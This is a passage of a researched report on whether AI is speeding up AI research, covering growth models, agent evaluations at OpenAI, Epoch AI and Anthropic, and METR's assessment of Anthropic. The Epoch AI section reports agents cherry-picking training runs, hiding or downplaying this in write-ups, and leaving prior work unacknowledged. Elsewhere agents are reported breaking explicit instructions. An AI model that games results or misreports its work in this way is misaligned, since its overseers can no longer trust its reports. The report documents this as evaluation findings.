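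Davidson says that within that range, the choice of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The formula suggests that the choice matters sooner. Davidson and Houlden's later simulation begins with 900 times as much research labour as before. With equal weights, that makes progress about 30 times as fast at ρ = 0, about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, and about 5 times as fast at the manufacturing value of −0.4.

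Weighing all this, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. At a recent pace of tenfold a year from software, that much growth would take five years.

### One large jump, then a stall

Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI until 2024, expects a much lower ceiling. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with the No Priors podcast, describes a popular theory in Silicon Valley that automating 50% of AI researchers' work would double the pace of progress, 90% would make it ten times as fast, and 99% a hundred times. McGrew calls this plainly wrong because researchers were not the scarce input. Even in 2024, the limits on OpenAI were how many chips it had, where they were and how well networks connected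 them.

McGrew estimates that companies now use their chips to make discoveries at about 35% of the best possible efficiency. Full automation might raise that to 90%. That would be a large jump, comparable to the one from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would change little, so progress would level off until companies got more chips.

Taken at face value, the move from 35% to 90% efficiency makes research about 2.6 times as productive, and perfect efficiency would raise that only to 2.9 times. With equal weights, that ceiling corresponds to a ρ of about −0.7, well below Davidson's range. Davidson and Houlden expected an initial jump of about eight times.

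McGrew's conclusion follows only if the best possible use of a chip stays the same. Better algorithms could improve that use by letting each chip run more experiments or by making each experiment more informative. The stall would last only if those gains ran out or were small, and whether they would is disputed. McGrew's first-hand experience of which input ran short at a leading company deserves weight, but the 35% figure comes from an interview and has no published method behind it.

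McGrew also has a commercial interest in the physical world being the main constraint. His factory-automation company, Arda, has raised $232 million, according to *OpenAI's former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy company data, and should now run experiments. Their most direct proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each improves an algorithm. If people with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well, compute would be only a weak bottleneck. Random assignment matters because in ordinary company data, the best researchers and the most promising ideas tend to get the most chips.

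Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small tests are reliable, AI researchers could do a lot with few chips. Other experiments would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, for instance by training old and new algorithms on the same data. If most of the gains came from data, they would think an explosion less likely, although AI might learn to produce better data by itself.

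None of this would be conclusive. Finding out whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford. A trial with human researchers also wouldn't show how far the result applies to a workforce of millions of AI systems.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomised trials themselves. Probably no one had published one by late 2026. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, were still citing the 2025 work on this question. They said one of the biggest unknowns was how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute is a bottleneck, and left a full account of its role to future research.

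In November, Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, discussed the case for making AI companies' data public, since the companies hold the evidence that would settle such questions. They already ration chips between research teams, so their records could show how much a team achieves when it gets fewer. But a company could separate the effect of the chips from the quality of the ideas only if it assigned some of the chips at random.

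## Tests at OpenAI and Epoch AI: which parts of AI research agents can do

Most of the growth models so far start from an AI that can do all of AI research. Current AI cannot, and in 2026 several groups tested which parts AI agents can do. Agents are AI systems that work through a task by themselves with tools such as a code editor. They did well at running and repairing experiments, and at raising a score that a computer can check. They did much worse at choosing what to investigate and at noticing that an idea had failed.

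### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company scores its agents on tasks its own researchers give them, rather than on a fixed set of test problems. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI's follow-up of November 2026, also titled *Research acceleration*, updated the figures to October. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training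 runs but failed at 75% of jobs writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Better models may not explain the whole rise. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have learned what to delegate. The rise could also understate the models' improvement, if researchers who trusted the agents more gave them harder tasks. If OpenAI still left out uncertain outcomes in November, it probably left out a lot of open-ended research, where success is hardest to judge.

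It is also hard to tell from a success rate alone how much time an agent saves. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and the researcher starts from scratch if the agent has failed. At a 46% success rate, a delegated task takes the researcher 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours on average, so the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.4 times as fast. At 79% it would be 2.7 times as fast, and at 25% only 1.1 times. The researcher could save more time than this, because a failed attempt often leaves some usable code.

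OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents at about that level or a little higher. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without, each is about 1.7 times as productive.

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. The evaluation organisation METR uses benchmarks to measure how long a task AI can complete. Naam extended METR's trend to September 2026 and got 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes.

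The gap is large, but much of it depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so a 50% standard would give a task length of hours instead of minutes. Failures unrelated to task length also count heavily against an agent at the higher standard. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%. Naam's comparison is better evidence that benchmarks overstate agents' reliability in everyday research than that agents are useless on tasks longer than 12 minutes.

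### Problems with a score

Agents do best when a computer can grade the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat expert researchers. For example, agents run by the company Prime Intellect beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible.

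In a similar internal test at Anthropic, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold gain doesn't mean that Claude could speed up Anthropic's own training runs as much, because engineers have already spent years tuning the code for those runs.

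In April 2026 Anthropic also gave agents the AI safety problem of how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They score the strong model on a scale from 0, where it performs only as well as the weak model, to 1, where it performs as well as it would have with correct labels. Anthropic's researchers had reached 0.23 after a week's work. The agents reached 0.97, a result that Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) lists with caveats about production scale. Anthropic saw no clear improvement when it tried the agents' method on one of its production models.

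Agents can sometimes manage with looser instructions. OpenAI let its model GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna. (Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after pretraining.) The Decoder reports that a researcher gave Sol a deliberately loose prompt to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. But Sol was carrying out a known procedure and did not have to improve on it.

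### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI used an evaluation called InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a new post-training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent has to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and keep going until it succeeds or gives up. Epoch AI then compares the agent's technique with one from a recent paper that the model has never seen.

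In the first round, that technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, worth thousands of dollars. Neither model had internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

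Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating training runs and keeping the best result. Runs vary by chance, so with enough repeats even a useless change will sometimes beat the baseline. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that picking the best run would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its extra runs out. Both agents also played down how much the techniques owed to earlier work. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

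Such write-ups take longer to check, which makes agents less useful. If checking the three-hour task in the example takes an hour and a half instead of half an hour, then at a 46% success rate, delegating it takes a person 3.1 hours on average, slightly longer than doing the work by hand.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad experiments, and presented as its main novelty another change that contributed little. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

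Agents fell short even when they were given the right idea, so a shortage of ideas cannot be the whole problem. However, the test covers only one invention and sets a high standard. Journals and conferences mostly publish methods that worked, and many capable researchers would fail to produce an equally good one on demand. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

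### A whole project, graded by the people who did it

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a less precise task, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's research question and asked it to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result as conference reviewers would.

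The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for AI use, additional GPU credits, and full web access. They did all the engineering without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented these as findings even though the tests were too small to support them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished early, with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

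Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. Many reviews raised the same problems that the human authors later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. They also broke explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running coding agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that a poor setup caused them. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favored their own approach to the question. The sample was also very small, at two papers.

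Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know who wrote them. Three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such results, because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

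Kirgis and colleagues say that agents can handle the engineering, while Owen and Bye consider carrying out ideas a bottleneck. These findings are compatible because code can run without errors and still fail to produce an improvement that depends on many small choices, such as which settings to try next or whether a bad first result means the idea is wrong. A researcher has to make those choices while doing the engineering, so it is hard to hand over one without the other.

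### The slowest tenth of the work

According to the weak-link argument, the tasks that still need humans limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI makes nine of them instant. The last week remains, so the project goes ten times as fast, and further improvement in the automated work can't raise that figure. If AI instead makes the automated work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 weeks, which is only about five times as fast.

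OpenAI's September report contains a version of this argument. As automation proceeds, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks limit how fast research can go. High-level planning may be one of them. In OpenAI's data, the use of agents grew in every category of research work between January and August 2026, but planning of this kind still made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

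Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek replied in July 2026 that progress can keep accelerating as long as AI takes over the remaining work quickly enough. The tenfold limit holds only while people still do a tenth of the work. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if it then takes over half of what is left, the limit rises to fortyfold.

This is arithmetically correct, but it requires AI to keep halving the remaining work, including the parts that have been hardest to automate. As a rough guide to the recent pace, OpenAI's figures show that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents failed to complete unaided fell from 77% to 54% between March and October. At that rate, it would halve about every 14 months, which is slower than the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues used for the first doubling of software quality. The decline could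 speed up with a better model, or slow down if the easiest tasks were automated first.

Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs. Automating more of the human work does not shorten that wait, so the wait sets a minimum length for many of the rounds in Ord's model.

### Does AI research lie wholly inside the favoured domain?

Although AI research happens on computers, not all of it is easy to check, so it may not all belong with the tasks at which AI improves fastest. A computer can test in minutes whether code trains a model faster. No such quick test can show whether a research direction is worth six months and thousands of chips, and a company may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen another.

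Epoch AI divided AI R&D into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI uses the same scheme, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. The well-scored successes are mainly in the middle of that list. Epoch AI also tried AI on its own staff's ordinary work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. Newer models still fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

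Agents fail at writing inference code three times out of four, even though the work is digital and engineers can measure the code's speed and test its output. Ease of checking therefore does not fully explain which tasks agents can do. Agents may struggle here because inference code has to fit into a large system that a company has built over years, while the code in a speed test stands alone. If so, they may improve quickly once companies train them on more of their internal systems.

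Research judgement might be harder to train because models have fewer chances to learn from results. A model can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in a day, but a company completes only a few of its largest training runs in a year. Still, the division of work between people and AI is already changing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

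Cunningham and colleagues' condition implies that the software loop can sustain itself even while people still do part of the research, if the automated part improves the software enough. The loop could then speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety work. Anthropic's agents made progress on supervising stronger models because researchers had defined success as a single number. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a new model would behave well when it believes no one is watching.

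## METR's assessment of Anthropic: how acceleration would show itself

Agents can get better at research tasks without making their company's models improve any faster. Outsiders need data that only the company holds to learn whether its overall progress has sped up. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of METR's argument.

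### What METR could see

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones using the date when most employees got access. METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

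METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check might have shown whether safety research was benefiting from the acceleration.

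Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason, which is plausible, was that this information could help other developers go faster. But algorithmic progress and bottlenecks also determine whether a software loop can keep going, and the public has little more than METR's word on both.

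### An index that rises faster

The main public evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of a benchmark index called the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger uncertainty comes from the scale, because an index like this has no natural unit. Suppose one model solves 50% of a test, the next solves 70% and the one after that 85%. The second step is smaller than the first if the last questions are only a little harder than the rest, but bigger if they are far harder, and then the same results look like an acceleration. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about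 equally well.

METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also rests on the redacted evidence. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

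The case for acceleration is weaker with public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

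Ramez Naam, who argued that METR's task lengths overstate what agents can do, also doubted the jump at Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's scale to the public one. The concern is that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. The essay also raises the possibility that Mythos Preview was a bigger model that used more compute than the trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

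METR's later data count against the second possibility. Models released after Mythos Preview made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam's point about the scale is harder to dismiss, because the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The public data suggest that Anthropic has sped up, though its pace may be well short of double what it was.

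### From eight times the code to faster progress

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly redacted, but Anthropic's published figures on code allow a rough check.

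The best-known of these figures, the 80% of approved code that AI writes, is weak evidence of how much faster work is going. Suppose engineers still write 100 lines a day, as they did before AI, and AI adds 400 lines of charts and dashboards that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI's share is then 80%, but the important work goes no faster.

The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the true gain, but stressed that others at METR disagreed.

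In the simplest model, Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI has not helped with the rest of their work. Uplift (how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it) is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If a researcher needs code and other work in fairly fixed proportions, they will have moved time from coding to the rest of the job. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code, and uplift is 2.75. If extra code can replace other work, they will have spent nearly all day coding, so AI need only have made coding about four times as fast, and uplift is 3.07.

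AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate of uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the range was wide. Correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa's central guess is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone.

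A researcher who is 2.5 times as productive still needs chips for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, research goes 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If half of earlier progress came from this extra compute and continues at its old pace, models improve 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast.

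| What grows | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per contributor | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 2.5 |
| Pace of research, with the same chips for experiments | 1.7 |
| Pace at which models improve | 1.3 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the same calculation in reverse, from the overall pace of progress to the uplift in labour it would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. If AI has doubled the overall pace, software progress must be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, saying that the best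 internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its early 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In METR (2026), a survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Redwood Research tests such claims by asking whether a company would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but fitted several hours' work into each hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely.

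The code figures imply a pace of about 1.3, and the headline result would require an uplift several times larger than Kwa's. But there may be little gap to explain, because METR's figure with all developers included is a pace of 1.4, which by the same arithmetic requires an uplift of about 3, close to Kwa's estimate. If there is a gap, part of it could be real change that Kwa's figures miss, since they describe the second quarter, when code output was still climbing quickly, and leave out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. Part of it could also be due to hiring or some other cause.

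A controlled trial would be the best way to measure the size of the uplift, but METR's second trial, begun in August 2025, gave an unreliable result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. Both problems make this method less reliable as AI becomes more useful.

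### What a doubling would mean for the software loop

The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck view, because more research labour has already doubled the pace. This changed Davidson's view only slightly, though, since a bottleneck could still appear later.

Even the minor update needs some care. If overall progress has doubled and half of it used to come from compute, software progress has roughly tripled. That would contradict a ceiling of 2, but not the ceiling of nearly 6 implied by the estimate for American manufacturing. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but Anthropic's number of chips still grew throughout, so the study cannot show what a company could do with a fixed stock of chips.

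*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling is weak evidence of compounding, because models could simply keep improving at twice the old rate, whereas a self-sustaining loop requires the rate to keep rising from one generation to the next. The two are hard to distinguish with only a year of data since the change. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

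### The warning threshold

Anthropic had already set a warning threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards it will have at each level of risk. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, described the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", provided that the doubling is "attributable to automation of AI R&D". According to Cotra, the policy's fuller definition, which took effect in July, uses as its baseline the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. Under this definition, Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes such a doubling or expects one.

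Anthropic regards this as an early warning. It is most worried about a feedback loop that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Software has recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year, so such a loop would produce three to ten years' worth of software progress in one year.

Crossing the threshold still matters in practice, because Anthropic plans to have finished several projects by then. These include unusually ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to finishing them all, and that they would not be enough even if it did.

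METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reasoning once, for the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

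In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason was that the best models already scored too high on Anthropic's tests of research tasks for the tests to show further improvement.

Anthropic did have a harder test, called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and a newer internal system, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. CoBench can therefore still measure progress, but its scores can't be converted into a speed, which is how the threshold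 is defined.

The private version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the report also called a true factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

On the same day as its main assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, quote METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In February, METR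 had thought the evidence too thin to support the conclusion. The company had better evidence in August, but summarised it poorly for the public. A reader would not have guessed from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company's own estimate was just below 2.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline in the definition. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. A faster baseline would make the multiple smaller.

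The required pace also depends on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8. For AI's share to amount to a full doubling, the total pace would have to reach 2.25. On Cotra's looser reading, a total pace of 2 is enough as long as AI is a plausible explanation for the doubling.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to settle a question that depends on whether the figure is 1.8 or 2.25. A threshold of exactly 2 can be triggered late, or never, even if everyone involved is honest. Since the threshold is meant to give early warning, Anthropic would do better to act when a doubling becomes plausible, which by its own private account it was in August.

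### Which signs would come first

The threshold relies on data from inside a company. Customers, rivals and statisticians might notice acceleration too, but if the change stayed within software, they would notice it later and less clearly.

| Who could see it | Possible signs | If the change stays in software |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff, and outsiders with access | Scores of unreleased models, time between model generations, research done without human help | First, possibly months ahead |
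| Customers and rivals | Scores and timing of released models, prices, revenue | Later, and only if the company releases or sells what it has built |
| Users of economic statistics | Productivity, employment, factory output | Last, and perhaps not at all before the loop has run its course |

Internal signs come first because a new model can start work on its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Anthropic plans to keep Model 2 for internal use only, so customers won't see its scores. Even insiders could miss the acceleration if they looked only at a general index, because a model built to do AI research can improve a lot at that job while barely improving on the index. On AECI, a general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, but on CoBench it was 12.5 points ahead.

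Customers see improvement when a company releases a model, and the company chooses when to do that. If it slows its releases for safety or commercial reasons, progress can look flat to outsiders even as it accelerates within the company. Conversely, a company that releases several models it had been holding back would seem to speed up even if its research had not.

Outsiders can follow revenue without any benchmark. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Combined growth could rise this way without either of the main companies accelerating. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the average moved towards Anthropic's rate as Anthropic became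 a larger part of the total. Revenue also depends on sales, so it would not show acceleration at a company that used its best model only for its own research.

Acceleration would show up even later in economic statistics. These measure companies' sales and employment, which a better training algorithm doesn't affect until somebody builds a product with it. Spending on data centres does appear early, but companies build them whether or not AI is doing the research, so a construction boom is poor evidence of a software loop.

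Acceleration would probably appear last in the physical fields. For its August report, Anthropic also looked for acceleration outside AI. Mowshowitz cites only one robotics researcher's estimate, which put the speed-up at about 10%. In biotechnology, people thought language models had not yet changed the development cycle much, because experiments still take as long as before. These are a handful of opinions, but they are consistent with AI's gains still being mostly digital. A government that waited for robots, new medicines or a jump in productivity would be looking where a software loop has the least visible effect.

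An accident is the most likely exception to this order. If agents broke into another company's computers, outsiders would learn something about the agents' abilities that day, regardless of what the developer had planned to disclose.

Outsiders also get the internal data late. Anthropic's August report described the company as it was on 15 July. The public learned that the threshold had plausibly been crossed by then when METR's review appeared 113 days later. If Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace, it made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate in that time.

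### What companies could be made to report

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed measures that would track automation more directly than benchmarks do. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people, which should rise as AI takes over the work. Two others are how researchers divide their time and the number of incidents in which AI systems undermine the people supervising them. They also wanted data on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and on whether human oversight is keeping up.

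Data on how researchers spend their time would help settle the dispute over uplift. Kwa's model gives a similar answer whether AI has made coding 4 times or 23 times as fast, but a 4-fold speedup implies that researchers now code nearly all day, while a 23-fold speedup implies that they code for a sixth of it. A company could find out which is closer with a simple time survey. Spending shares are easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a company that buys a lot of chips because they have become cheap will show the same shift from people to capital as one that has automated its research.

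Few rules require any of this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require them to measure how much of their research is done by AI, or how fast their unreleased models are improving. A company could comply fully by sending a summary like the one Anthropic published in August.

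The most detailed evidence so far therefore came from a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable candidate. OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported the idea. But a company that invites an evaluator can decide what the evaluator may publish and whether to invite it again. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

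Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is a much stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a government. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company. A standing duty to give regulators the unredacted figures in confidence would serve the same purpose without a subpoena each time, and would also cover companies that never invite outside assessors.

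## Robots and factories: why physical capability lags, and for how long

Robots' test scores have climbed quickly since September 2026, but AI is still far better at proving theorems than at loading a dishwasher. How long this gap lasts depends on whether better software can make up for slow experiments, scarce data and a shortage of machines.

### Three results from November 2026

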